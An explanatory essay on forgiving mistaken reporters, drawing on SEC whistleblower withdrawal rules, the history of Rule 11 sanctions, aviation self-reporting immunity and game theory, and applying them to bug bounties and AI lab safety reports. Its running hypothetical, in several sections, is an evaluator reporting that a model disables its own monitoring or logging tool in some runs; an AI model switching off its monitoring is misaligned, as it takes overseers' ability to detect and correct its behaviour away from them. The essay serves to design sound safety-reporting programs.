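Reviewers will sometimes penalize an honest reporter, however carefully a program writes its rules. A program can undo some of that harm by forgiving people afterward, which means canceling a penalty its rules would otherwise impose. This differs from a lenient rule, such as Cantina's rule of returning deposits after ordinary mistakes, which leaves no penalty to forgive.

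Forgiveness can take several forms, which help different people.

| Form | How it works | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal window | After a warning, the reporter can take back a bad report without penalty | People who learn from the warning that they were wrong |
| First-offense allowance | The first bad report, or the first few, carry no penalty | Newcomers who are still learning the rules |
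| Expiring strikes | Old mistakes stop counting after a set time | People who report often over many years |
| Refund on appeal | The program returns the penalty if later evidence supports the report | People whose reports were true but unproven |
| Immunity for prompt self-correction | Reporters who point out their own mistake first pay nothing | People who keep checking after they file |

### How the SEC lets people withdraw

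The SEC makes allowance for early mistakes and gives people time to withdraw a bad application for a whistleblower award. Under *Eligibility and forms*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the SEC's whistleblower office must warn people if it considers their application frivolous or unrelated to the case. They then have 30 days to withdraw it. If they do, the SEC ignores it when deciding whether to bar them from the program.

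The office gives this warning only for the first three applications it judges to be bad. Every later bad application can count toward the three that justify a permanent bar. Someone who withdrew the first three could therefore file two more bad applications without risking a bar, but a sixth could lead to one. The window does not cover knowingly false statements.

The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2021) shows why the window needs a limit. The applicant had filed hundreds of applications since November 2017, relying on tips about their own mortgage foreclosure. In March 2021 the whistleblower office warned them about four applications. They withdrew one the next day and let the deadline pass on the other three, and the SEC barred them in September. They had also repeatedly filed, withdrawn and refiled claims. Without a limit on withdrawals, they could have continued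 this indefinitely, using up staff time on each round.

Another applicant responded to a warning in January 2021 by withdrawing every pending application, then told the SEC a few days later that they had changed their mind. A program can prevent this by making withdrawals final unless the reporter has new evidence.

The procedure can also be harsh. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2025) concerns someone who filed three applications based on tips about market manipulation, although the cases did not involve market manipulation. The applicant did not withdraw the applications, and argued that they had not known their tips needed to name specific companies. The SEC barred the applicant permanently. One warning had covered all three applications, so the applicant had no chance to learn from the first strike before receiving the other two. If strikes are meant to change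 people's behavior, a program should count all bad reports made before the first warning as one strike.

#### Withdrawing a safety warning

The SEC's withdrawal window applies to award applications, not to tips. Someone who withdraws an application gives up only a claim to money, but withdrawing a safety warning may remove information that other people need.

A withdrawal window can be used to pressure people into silence. Suppose the lab tells the evaluator who reported the logging failures that her report looks unfounded and that she has 30 days to withdraw it. She still thinks the danger is real, but she withdraws the report because she fears the penalty. The lab now has a record of an employee retracting a safety concern, which would be useful to it if the model later caused harm.

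A safety program can reduce this danger by keeping the evidence on file after a withdrawal and canceling only the penalty. It can also let reporters correct a report instead of withdrawing it. The evaluator could then change "the model disables its monitoring" to "the model disabled a logging tool in 6 of 400 runs, and the cause is disputed". Someone independent of the lab's managers should decide which reports lead to a warning.

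### Rule 11 before the window

American courts have tried punishing baseless filings both with and without first giving the filer time to withdraw them. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes lawyers and people who represent themselves responsible for what they file in federal court. It has had three main versions.

The original Rule 11, from 1938, tested what a lawyer actually believed. By signing a document, the lawyer certified that, as far as they knew, there was good ground for it, and a court could discipline them only for a willful violation. Ripps and Drowatzky (1997) write in *Federal Rule 11* that judges rarely used the rule because they struggled to define the state of mind that deserved punishment. Kritzer and Zemans (1993), in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, cite figures showing that judges imposed sanctions in only 3 reported cases between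 1938 and 1976.

In 1983 the courts' rulemakers replaced this with an objective test. Lawyers now had to make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law before filing, and honest belief was no longer an excuse. In effect, federal courts had switched from a knowledge rule to a negligence rule. Judges also had to sanction any violation they found, and the sanction could include the other side's legal fees. Trial judges imposed sanctions in 379 reported cases from 1983 to 1989.

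Many lawyers began to use the rule as a weapon. *The Case Against the Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2011* (Hoffman, 2011) describes lawyers who responded to a request for sanctions by asking the judge to sanction the request itself. These side disputes took time away from the cases. In the survey of judges described below, 95 percent said at least some requests for sanctions were groundless, and 31 percent said many or most were.

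The 1983 version also discouraged lawyers from admitting mistakes. The committee that later revised it noted that some lawyers were reluctant to drop a doubtful claim, because a judge might treat the withdrawal as evidence that they should never have filed it. A bug bounty can create the same problem. If the program penalizes every wrong report, a tester who discovers a week after filing that her setup was faulty may do better to say nothing and hope the reviewers don't notice.

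### What the 1991 studies found

The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) is the most detailed study of the version of the rule without a window. The center, which does research for the federal courts, searched the records of 55,328 cases in five districts and found 980 in which someone had asked for sanctions or a judge had raised them. It also reviewed published opinions and sent all 751 federal trial judges a questionnaire, which 564 completed.

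The researchers estimated that sanctions would come up in 2 to 3 percent of cases. Judges imposed them in 20 to 31 percent of their rulings, depending on the district, and usually ordered a payment to the other side. The median payment ranged from $1,000 to $3,776. Individual judges differed widely. In Arizona, for example, one judge imposed sanctions in none of their rulings and another did so in 57 percent.

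When judges ruled on possible sanctions against plaintiffs, they imposed them 27 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 23 percent for defendants. Plaintiffs may have filed more baseless documents, or judges may have found weak accusations easier to spot than weak denials.

#### Civil rights plaintiffs

Critics worried most about civil rights cases, in which plaintiffs often ask courts to extend the law or have to sue before they can get the evidence. Sanctions did come up more often in these cases. In Arizona, they came up in an estimated 6.9 percent of civil rights cases, compared with 3.4 percent of contract cases and 2.3 percent of injury cases.

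But judges were less likely to punish civil rights plaintiffs who had lawyers, or those lawyers, than everyone else.

| District | Rulings that imposed sanctions on civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers, or on their lawyers | Rulings that imposed sanctions in all other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 7% | 28% |
| District of Columbia | 12% | 22% |
| Northern Georgia | 17% | 28% |
| Eastern Michigan | 26% | 32% |
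| Western Texas | 23% | 33% |

These lower rates are only partly reassuring. Judges may have been protecting civil rights lawyers, or opponents may have accused those lawyers on weaker grounds. Lawyers have to answer even the accusations that fail, and a small firm may not have the time.

One of the researchers read the files of every civil rights case in the five districts that ended in sanctions. He concluded that judges had not punished any good-faith argument for changing the law. In one Arizona case, a judge ordered a plaintiff and his lawyer to pay $6,000, then excused the lawyer from paying to avoid a chilling effect. The judge still made the client pay fees under another law.

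Only 5 percent of the judges who answered thought that Rule 11 had held back the development of the law. Lawyers' answers were more worrying. In the spring of 1991, researchers working with the American Judicature Society contacted 4,496 lawyers in 11 federal districts, and 3,358 replied. Kritzer and Zemans explain that the questions covered cases lawyers had turned down for fear of sanctions. *Hindsight, Regret, and Safe Harbors in Rule 11 Litigation* (Yablon, 2004) reports that 19.3 percent of lawyers said the rule had deterred them in the past year from filing claims or defenses they believed had merit.

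The two results are compatible because judges see only the cases that lawyers file. Lawyers also know about the cases they turned away, but they may overrate their own claims, and a lawyer who dropped one small argument counts the same as one who rejected ten clients. The 19.3 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many good lawsuits were never filed. It is still some of the most direct evidence that a negligence rule with mandatory penalties can deter people who think they are right.

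### What changed after 1993

The current version of Rule 11 took effect in December 1993. It keeps the objective test but lets judges decide whether to impose a sanction, and it limits sanctions to what is needed for deterrence. Under a provision added that year, lawyers who want sanctions must first send the request to their opponent, and can file it with the court only if the opponent has not withdrawn or corrected the disputed document within 21 days. A judge who raises the issue independently does not have to wait.

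Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the new rule was "toothless" and that people could file reckless claims knowing they had nothing to lose. Ripps and Drowatzky also wanted to abolish the window because they thought it let lawyers file frivolous suits with impunity. They accepted that this might not happen on a large scale but feared it would make the profession look bad.

Disputes over sanctions became much less common. Yablon searched a legal database for federal trial court decisions that mentioned sanctions near "Rule 11". He found 547 in 1992, 387 in 1994 and 251 in 2002. He admits the search was crude and included cases that mentioned the rule only in passing, but this was true both before and after the change.

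Baseless lawsuits do not seem to have surged. In *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11*, Shapard, Cort and colleagues (1995) surveyed judges and lawyers about the new version. Only 9 percent of judges and 10 percent of lawyers who mainly represented defendants said baseless lawsuits had become a bigger problem. Defendants' lawyers had the most reason to complain about the window, yet 61 percent supported it, as did 70 percent of judges and 80 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers.

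Support among judges then grew. Rauma and Willging (2005), in *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views*, surveyed 400 judges, of whom 278 replied. Of those, about 85 percent supported the window, and 91 percent opposed making sanctions compulsory again. Only 4 percent preferred the version of the rule proposed by members of Congress, which would have abolished the window and restored compulsory sanctions.

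This support is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges may like whichever rule they are used to. In 1991, 80 percent of judges wanted to keep the version without a window. The most useful opinions come from judges who joined the bench before 1992 and had worked under both versions. Of these judges, 78 percent supported the window, and 45 percent said disputes over sanctions had declined since its introduction, while 5 percent said they had increased.

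These opinions can't measure how many people still decide not to sue, since a judge may believe that the window treats everyone fairly without knowing that number. Asking lawyers again whether they had dropped good claims would have been more informative, but the 2005 survey went only to judges.

#### Deciding before the result is known

Yablon thinks the window also helped because judges now usually consider requests for sanctions before they know the result of the case. Before 1993, about half of the requests came during or after the decision that ended the case, when the judge already knew that the claim had failed. Now lawyers have to make the request early enough for their opponent to withdraw.

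This matters because people tend to see a result as predictable once they know it. In an experiment that Yablon describes, 167 federal magistrate judges read about a prisoner who had appealed against a Rule 11 sanction. The researchers told each judge one of three results and asked which had been the most likely. Of the judges told that the appeal court had upheld the sanction, 81.5 percent said that was the most likely result, compared with 27.8 percent of those told that the court had overturned it.

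An AI lab could apply the same idea by having someone judge the evaluator's care before anyone reruns her tests. That person would see her 400 runs and her notes, but not the reviewers' failure to reproduce the behavior.

### Aviation's immunity for people who report themselves

American pilots can avoid some penalties by reporting their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The system also accepts reports from air traffic controllers, mechanics and others, and NASA removes reporters' names before sharing the information.

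Suppose a pilot accidentally flies at the wrong altitude. If the pilot reports this to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their license, even if it learns of the mistake from another source. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found the pilot responsible for another violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rules.

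Pilots who file a report get immunity for their own violations, not for mistakes in the report. That protection gives them a reason to file, whereas forgiving a wrong report only removes a reason to stay silent. This immunity is therefore a poor model for how to treat an evaluator who turns out to be mistaken about a danger.

Aviation's reporting system is a better model for an evaluator who breaks a rule while investigating a possible violation. If she sends her logs to an engineer who lacks permission to see them, the lab could forgive her as long as she reports the breach within ten days, did not intend it and exposed no customer data. That would make it harder for an employer to punish her for how she reported a danger. An outside body could receive the report, as in aviation, so she would not have to confess to the people she had criticized.

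### Why forgiveness helps when people misread each other

Game theory offers a general reason to forgive. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or betray each other. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 points and the other gets nothing.

A strategy called tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which players could see each other's moves correctly. But it works badly when players make mistakes. If one player misreads cooperation as betrayal, they retaliate, the other retaliates in return, and the feud continues until another misreading happens to end it.

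The damage can be calculated. Let c be the share of moves on which each player cooperates in the long run, e the chance of misreading a move, and g the chance of forgiving an apparent betrayal. A player sees cooperation with probability q = (1 − e)c + e(1 − c), so in the long run:

c = q + g(1 − q)

Suppose players misread 5 percent of moves.

| Share of apparent betrayals forgiven | How often each player cooperates |
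|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One in ten | 76% |
| One in three | 92% |

Forgiveness is wise only within limits. A single betrayal gains the betrayer 2 extra points, and one round of retaliation then takes away 3. If the other player forgives one betrayal in three, the expected loss falls to 2 points and the betrayer breaks even. If the other player forgives more often than that, the betrayer gains points on average.

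A lab and its testers are in a similar position. The lab may mistake an honest error for carelessness and penalize it, and the tester may respond by withholding the next flaw or posting it online. Forgiving some apparent abuse can prevent this. A mistaken ban does more harm than a mistake in the game, because a banned tester has no next round in which to restore trust.

Forgiveness works by preserving a relationship with the reporter, so the argument for it is much weaker when someone opens an account, sends 50 reports and never returns.

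### Three strikes

Many programs ban people after a fixed number of bad reports, and small differences in what counts as a bad report can determine whether honest testers are banned. Suppose a tester files ten reports and is banned after the third bad one. Suppose also that reviewers reject 30 percent of an honest tester's reports and wrongly judge 5 percent to be careless. They reject 90 percent of a careless tester's reports and correctly judge 63 percent to be careless.

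If p is the chance that any one report earns a strike, the chance of a ban is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸

The table applies this formula to two rules and adds a version in which testers can withdraw their first three rejected reports, as SEC applicants can.

| What counts as a strike | Honest testers banned | Careless testers banned |
|---|---|---|
| Every rejection | 62% | More than 99% |
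| Every rejection after the first three | 5% | More than 99% |
| Only reports judged careless | 1% | 99% |

A rule that counts every rejection bans most honest testers. Either of the other rules keeps nearly all of them and still removes almost all careless ones.

Forgiving the first three rejections only delays bans on honest testers. Under that rule, an honest tester has a 58 percent chance of being banned by the 20th report. Even if only reports judged careless count toward a ban, the chance reaches 46 percent after 50 reports, so the program would lose many of its most active contributors.

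Letting strikes expire largely solves this. If the tester files ten reports a year and the count resets each January, the chance of a ban over five years falls from 46 percent to about 6 percent. A careless tester who files at the same rate would still almost certainly be banned by the end of the first year.

These figures assume that each judgment is independent and that reviewers misjudge all honest testers equally often. Reviewers may more often misjudge a tester who studies rare failures. If they wrongly judged 20 percent of that tester's reports to be careless, the chance of a ban within ten reports would be 32 percent. A program should have a second reviewer check the third strike before banning anyone.

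A 2004 bill in Congress would have created a three-strikes rule for lawyers, suspending them from a federal district for a year after three violations of Rule 11 there at any point in their career. Rauma and Willging found that 11 percent of judges had encountered a lawyer with three violations. Forty percent thought the proposal's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, 25 percent thought the opposite, and nearly half said courts would need a new database to track violations. Bug bounty platforms already keep such records, so strikes are easier for them to administer.

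### Refunds for people who turn out to be right

Sometimes the reviewer makes the mistake. The Federal Judicial Center found 69 published appeal decisions from 1984 through 1989 that overturned Rule 11 sanctions, compared with 108 that upheld them. In about 13 of the 69, the appeal court decided that the judge had punished someone for filing a claim that deserved to succeed.

Published decisions make this look more common than it is, because courts are more likely to publish surprising results. In the five districts' own records, appeal courts had overturned only four sanctions, though many appeals were still undecided.

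Refunds can turn a careful reporter's expected loss into a gain. In the earlier example of a strict rule with a $6,000 penalty, careful reporters paid an average of $3,600 in penalties per report and expected to lose $600 per report. If a third of their rejected reports later proved correct and the program refunded those penalties, the average penalty would fall to $2,400. They would then expect to gain $600 per report, even before any late reward. Careless reporters would benefit much less, because few of their rejected reports would turn out to be right.

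AI safety reports may take a long time to prove. If customers start to see a logging failure a year after release, the evaluator who reported it should be able to reopen her case, so a 30-day limit on appeals would be too short. A program could set a deadline for complaints about the original decision but accept new evidence at any time.

### Whether forgiveness weakens the penalty

If people expect forgiveness, they have less reason to be careful. In the earlier comparison of liability rules, careless reporters lost an average of $2,880 per report under a negligence rule with a $6,000 penalty. With an unlimited withdrawal window, they could wait for a warning, withdraw and pay nothing. They would then gain $900 per report, the same as if the program had no penalty.

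Careful reporters would also gain, but only $180 per report, because reviewers rarely penalize them. Careless reporters would gain $3,780, 21 times as much. An unlimited window therefore mostly helps the people the penalty was meant to deter.

Limiting how many reports each person can withdraw solves most of the problem. With a limit of three, a careless person can earn about $2,700 from three free reports but expects to lose money on the fourth. For a program with a few hundred known testers, that may be an acceptable cost for keeping honest newcomers. Like a cap on submissions, the limit has to apply to people rather than accounts, because someone with 50 accounts would have 150 free reports worth about $135,000.

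It also matters whether people can predict when the program will forgive them. In the same example, the program could cancel three out of every four penalties at random, and careless reporters would still lose $45 per report on average. They couldn't exploit the forgiveness because they wouldn't know which penalties would be canceled. Random forgiveness would be hard to defend to the people who were still penalized, but a case-by-case appeals panel has a similar effect, because nobody can be sure of winning.

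A program can also be more generous to people who come forward before they receive a warning. Yablon points out that a warning may reveal a mistake to someone who skipped the checks, while someone who was bluffing already knew the claim was bad and learns only that the other side has noticed. Bluffers hoping for a bounty have little reason to withdraw while the bluff might still work, so unlimited immunity for early self-correction gives them little. Early self-correction also saves reviewers the work of checking the report.

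Because lawyers used the window and bad lawsuits did not surge, Yablon infers that most disputes under Rule 11 involved lawyers who had been careless or, less often, had gambled on a long shot, and that few involved bluffers. Bug bounties may attract more bluffers, because an AI tool can produce a report for a few dollars, while a lawsuit takes time and money to prepare and a lawyer has a reputation to protect. Employees who report dangers are more like the lawyers. They file rarely, under their own names or at some risk of being identified, so they could safely have a longer window and more second chances than anonymous bounty hunters.

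## Judging reports fairly and measuring who leaves

Every rule described so far, including the forgiving ones, relies on someone to decide whether a report was wrong and whether its author was careless. If that person makes too many mistakes, honest reporters will leave even if the rule is well designed.

### Who should decide

The engineers who built the criticized system know the most about it, so they should help establish whether a report is right. But they should not decide whether to penalize the reporter, because a finding of carelessness would discredit their own critic.

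Even unbiased staff can misread a report. Of the 24 bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 16 had disagreed with a company's evaluation of a flaw. Eight said company staff had misunderstood reports, sometimes because they had not read them thoroughly or did not grasp the technical details. Two said they might not report a flaw, to avoid arguing about whether it was in scope. These accounts come only from the hunters, one of whom admitted to sometimes forgetting to read a program's full scope.

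Bug bounty platforms offer mediation, but they generally can't overrule the company. Eight interviewees criticized the mediation and five were positive about it. Four thought that platforms favored the companies that pay them. An appeal body for AI safety reports therefore needs the power to cancel a penalty and an income that the lab can't cut off after losing a case. The lab could, for example, pay for several years in advance. The appeal body also needs access to the lab's logs and engineers, or it will make technical mistakes.

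### From a wrong report to a penalty

For the evaluator who reported the logging failures, a fair procedure would have five steps:

1. Engineers test her claim and record what they did, including how many runs they tried and on which version of the model.
2. If they conclude that she was wrong, someone outside the team decides whether she was careless, based on what she knew when she filed.
3. The lab gives her written reasons for both findings and names any check it thinks she skipped.
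4. She has two weeks to reply before any penalty takes effect.
5. If she still disagrees, she can appeal to the outside body.

This would be too expensive for a $10 deposit, where a one-line reason and a quick second look are enough. It makes sense for bans, large fines and anything that affects a person's job.

The first two findings need to be separate because careful people are often wrong. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes AI agents that looked for flaws in web applications and wrote a working demonstration of each one. The researchers ran these demonstrations against the real applications, and many of the reported flaws still proved false. In one case, an agent flagged one user's access to another's data as a flaw, but the company's rules allowed both users to see it. A human tester who made the same mistake would have had no easy way to discover it.

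The reason for a rejection also gives little evidence of how carefully the reporter worked. Zheng and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejecting HackerOne reports into 15 groups, concentrating on reports of leaked information. Several groups depend on facts about the company, such as a risk it has accepted or a feature that works as intended, and only the spam group is strong evidence against the reporter.

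Giving reasons for a rejection also helps to keep people. *Not Good Enough, but Try Again!* (Aaltonen and Wattal, 2025) studied a change at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. After the site began to explain more clearly why it had rejected a newcomer's first question, the share of rejected newcomers who contributed again rose by about 21.7 percentage points. The result held up under small changes to the statistical method in an earlier version of the study, *Rejecting and Retaining New Contributors in Open Knowledge Collaboration* (2020).

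The clearer notices kept more people but did not seem to improve their questions. A safety program that explains its rejections should therefore expect more second reports, but those reports may not be more careful. The effect could be smaller where a second mistake costs the reporter money, since mistakes on Stack Overflow do not.

### How much proof to require

Whoever judges carelessness has to know how sure to be before finding that someone was careless. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* shows that this standard produces the best results only by chance.

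In Kaplow's model, some people can commit a harmful act and others can commit a harmless act that looks similar. An authority examines some of these acts and punishes people if the evidence is strong enough. Accepting weaker evidence deters more harmful acts but also more harmless ones. In a reporting program, the harmful act is filing a careless report and the harmless act is filing a careful one.

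In simplified form, the standard of proof is right when:

D·(h − b) = C·v

Here D is the number of careless reports that a slightly weaker standard would deter, h is the harm each one does to others, and b is what its sender would have gained. C is the number of careful reports the weaker standard would drive away, and v is the value lost with each. The program should accept weaker proof if the left side is larger and demand stronger proof if the right side is larger.

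Suppose reviewers are deciding whether missing test logs are enough to prove carelessness. Among wrong reports without logs, 60 percent are careless, so a "more likely than not" standard would allow this rule. The rule would deter 20 careless reports a year. Each costs reviewers $400 and gains its sender $100, so the net benefit of deterring them would be $6,000. The rule would also drive away two careful reports.

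If a careful report is worth $1,000, the program loses $2,000 and the change is worthwhile. If a careful report is worth $50,000, the program loses $100,000 and should demand more proof. The 60 percent figure is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to decide whether the change is worthwhile. A fixed threshold of 75 or 95 percent would have the same defect.

Kaplow's basic model counts only the benefit that people get from their own harmless acts. Also counting a safety report's benefit to strangers strengthens the case for requiring strong proof before penalizing a reporter.

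*On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) lists employee discipline among the decisions that involve this tradeoff, and finds that a stronger standard of proof can increase the number of innocent people punished. Suppose 50 careful reports fail each year and a program penalizes 10 percent of the people who made them, which is five mistaken penalties. If a stronger standard cuts the rate to 6 percent, but the number of failed careful reports rises to 100 because people are less afraid to report, the program makes six. Counting mistaken penalties is therefore a poor way to measure chilling.

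Kaplow also finds that combining a larger penalty with a stricter standard of proof can deter the same amount of harm while discouraging careful reporters less. For example, suppose a $1,000 penalty falls on 60 percent of careless failures and 10 percent of careful ones. Each failed report then costs careless reporters an average of $600 and careful reporters $100. If the program doubles the penalty and demands enough proof to cut those rates to 30 and 2 percent, careless reporters still pay an average of $600, but careful ones pay only $40. This works less well if testers are poor or afraid of large losses. Instead of accepting weaker proof, a program can also check more failed reports for carelessness. The extra checks take staff time, but they achieve the same deterrence while discouraging careful reporters less.

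### How often reviewers are wrong

Reviewers could once treat good writing as a sign of careful work, but AI-written reports have made it a poor guide, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a research survey. Reviewers have to look instead at what the reporter did, such as how many times they reran a test.

Reviewers may also favor testers with high reputations. Zheng and colleagues compared 259 pairs of similar reports. The tester with the higher reputation got the better result in 60 percent of the pairs and the worse result in 25 percent. In the remaining pairs, the testers had equal reputations.

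The researchers also found that, among reports a trained language model had rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59 percent of those from high-reputation testers but only 31 percent of those from low-reputation testers. Better evidence from high-reputation testers may again explain part of the gap, but hiding the reporter's name and score from whoever judges carelessness would remove the risk of favoritism with little effort.

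#### Language models as reviewers

Language models are better suited to sorting a queue of reports than to deciding on penalties. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 earlier reports and reviewers' reasons for rejecting some of them. On reports of leaked information, the share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29 to 86 percent, but it still rejected 11 percent of the valid ones.

That error rate looks more acceptable to a manager than to a tester. In a queue of 1,000 reports, 250 of them valid, the model would reject about 27 valid reports and 642 invalid ones. The manager would see that only 4 percent of the rejections were mistakes, but a tester who reported a real flaw would face an 11 percent chance of rejection. For a flaw worth $5,000, that risk costs the tester about $550 on average, before any penalty.

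Models have also done badly at judging how severe a flaw is. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, on 240 reports whose severity the company and the tester had agreed on. With the best instructions, a model chose the right level for just under 50 percent of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right 39 percent of the time.

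Most of the models' errors were overestimates, partly because the models treated a flaw's possible consequences as something the tester had shown. In one case, a more advanced model assumed that an attacker could take over a whole account, when the report had claimed only that users could change an email address without a password. Published human ratings also disagreed on three of the four reports that the researchers examined most closely. Penalties for exaggerating severity, such as the one in Cantina's earlier rules, can therefore be unfair even for ordinary software flaws.

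Adding more AI reviewers does not necessarily make judgments of reports more accurate. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a claim about a nonexistent flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the claim. A single practical test disproved it. Agents that share a blind spot can also unanimously reject a true report, so a program should run a practical test before it penalizes anyone.

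#### Testing the reviewers

A lab can measure its reviewers' error rate by sending them test reports with known answers. Suppose it writes 40 reports that are wrong but careful, and reviewers call six of them careless. The measured error rate is 15 percent, though with so few reports the true rate could be from about 6 to 30 percent.

In the earlier comparison of liability rules, careful reporters facing a $6,000 penalty left if reviewers misjudged more than about 10 percent of their failures. With a $1,500 penalty, they stayed up to about 39 percent. This lab could therefore justify the $1,500 penalty but not the $6,000 one. It could also send reviewers the same report under a famous name and an unknown one to see whether reputation affects their judgment.

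### Looking for reports that nobody sent

Chilling leaves no record, so a program has to infer it from several kinds of indirect evidence.

#### Counts of valid severe reports

A program should count valid reports of severe flaws before and after the rule change. The total number of reports is a poor guide because a good rule should reduce spam. Wang and colleagues provide a useful template in their study of Google's bug bounty, although they examined a rise in rewards rather than a penalty. They counted high-value bugs each month, compared the counts with those from two Google programs whose rewards had not changed, and separated newcomers from returning testers.

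The comparison programs matter more now that AI tools are finding so many real flaws. If severe reports rise by half at those programs but stay level at one lab, that lab may have lost a third of the severe reports it would have received. The lab should also grade severity the same way throughout. If it switched from human graders to a model that overrates severity, the count of severe reports could rise even as honest testers left.

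These changes are hard to measure precisely, even in large programs. Wang and colleagues had 957 bugs from Google's main program, but their estimate of the immediate change in all bugs ranged from a fall of eight a month to a rise of 28.

#### Return rates and surveys

A program can also check what share of people file again after their first report fails, as in the Stack Overflow study. If that share falls from 40 to 25 percent after a new penalty, some of the people who left were probably honest. The measure works for bounty hunters but not for employees, who may find only one serious danger in a career.

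For employees, an anonymous survey is more useful. It should ask whether they considered reporting a danger in the past year but decided not to, and why. A lab should run the survey both before and after changing the rule, and include former employees. The surveys of lawyers about Rule 11 asked a similar question.

Staff who don't trust the survey can use a coin flip when asked whether they have withheld a report. Each person flips a coin privately, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60 percent say yes, about 20 percent have probably withheld a report, but no single "yes" proves that the person did. The coin adds noise, so with 100 people the estimate could be off by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction.

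#### Planted flaws

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes that companies deliberately add a flaw to their software and pay whoever finds it. The main purpose is to encourage testers to search, but the paper notes that the flaw can also show how many testers are active.

Suppose a lab knows from trials that 40 percent of active testers find and report a planted flaw. If 20 people report it in one quarter, about 50 testers are active. If only eight report an equally difficult flaw after a new penalty, either the number of active testers has fallen to about 20, or some testers have found the flaw and kept quiet.

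Testers may suspect that a company is calling a real flaw "planted" to pay less for it. To prevent this, the company can describe the planted flaw to a notary in advance or publish a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that the company can open later but can't alter. Gersbach and colleagues also suggest giving priority to reports from testers who found the planted flaw. That would speed up triage without penalizing anyone, but it would delay a serious warning from a one-time reporter.

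A lab that plants only obvious flaws to test whether penalties discourage reporting would miss much of the effect that matters for AI safety, because testers who are sure they are right have little to fear from a penalty. The lab should also plant flaws that are hard to prove, such as a model that switches off a logging tool in 1.5 percent of runs, and use a test copy so that no customer is at risk.

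### Whether a rule has paid for itself

Once a company has estimated how many severe reports it lost, it can compare that loss with the money it saved. Oyama and colleagues, whose model of friction appeared earlier, show that a rule has helped the company if:

savings > damage per severe flaw × drop in valid severe reports

The test compares what the company no longer spends on triage and bounties with the losses in the worst case, in which attackers exploit every flaw that testers stopped reporting. If the savings are larger, the rule must have helped. If they aren't, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may find only a few of those flaws.

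For AI safety, the damage should include all the harm a flaw causes until someone fixes it. A model that disables its own monitoring can cause harm repeatedly without any attacker.

The test uses lost reports because breaches are too rare to be a practical measure. In their main example, Oyama and colleagues estimate that for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, a company would need to observe about 13 events for the drop in reports but 112 for the rise in breaches. They assume 0.058 breaches per period before the rule, and at that rate 112 breaches would take more than 1,900 periods. Both event counts are minimums, since real records also contain delays and unrelated changes.

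If a platform's usual statistics show only success per tester, it may miss the harm and think the rule is an improvement, because that figure can rise when experts leave. In the same example, each remaining expert has fewer rivals, so their chance of being first to find a given severe bug rises from 1.7 to 2.3 percent. But the chance that any expert finds it first falls from about 44 to 20 percent.

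### An invented quarterly review

Suppose a lab starts requiring a $500 deposit with each report, which careless reporters forfeit. It received 24 valid severe reports in the quarter before the change. Severe reports then rose by 25 percent at a similar program with no new rule, so the lab would have expected 30 without the deposit. It estimates the other figures in the same way.

| | Expected without the deposit | Actual |
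|---|---|---|
| Reports reviewed | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cost of reviewing them | $300,000 | $120,000 |
| Bounties paid | $150,000 | $90,000 |
| Testers who filed | 200 | 60 |
| Valid severe reports | 30 | 18 |
| Valid severe reports per tester | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The lab saved $240,000 and lost 12 severe reports, so the deposit passes the test if a severe flaw does less than $20,000 of damage on average. If the lab had compared only with the previous quarter, it would have counted six lost reports instead of 12. Success per tester doubled, even though the lab learned of 40 percent fewer severe flaws.

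If each flaw could do $15,000 of damage, the worst case is $180,000 and the deposit has helped. At $200,000 per flaw, the worst case is $2.4 million and the test is inconclusive, because the deposit would have helped only if fewer than 10 percent of the missing flaws went on to do that much damage. The public should set a stricter limit, because the $60,000 in unpaid bounties is money that testers lost. Excluding that amount reduces the savings to $180,000 and the limit from $20,000 to $15,000 per flaw.

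One quarter is too short to be confident about the drop. By the same kind of calculation that Oyama and colleagues used, the lab would need about 48 severe reports after the change to detect a 40 percent fall reliably, which would take nearly three quarters. If severe flaws could do great harm, the lab should not wait that long. It could suspend the deposit for reports of severe flaws and keep it for the rest. If severe reports then return to about 30 a quarter while the comparison program stays level, the deposit probably caused the drop.
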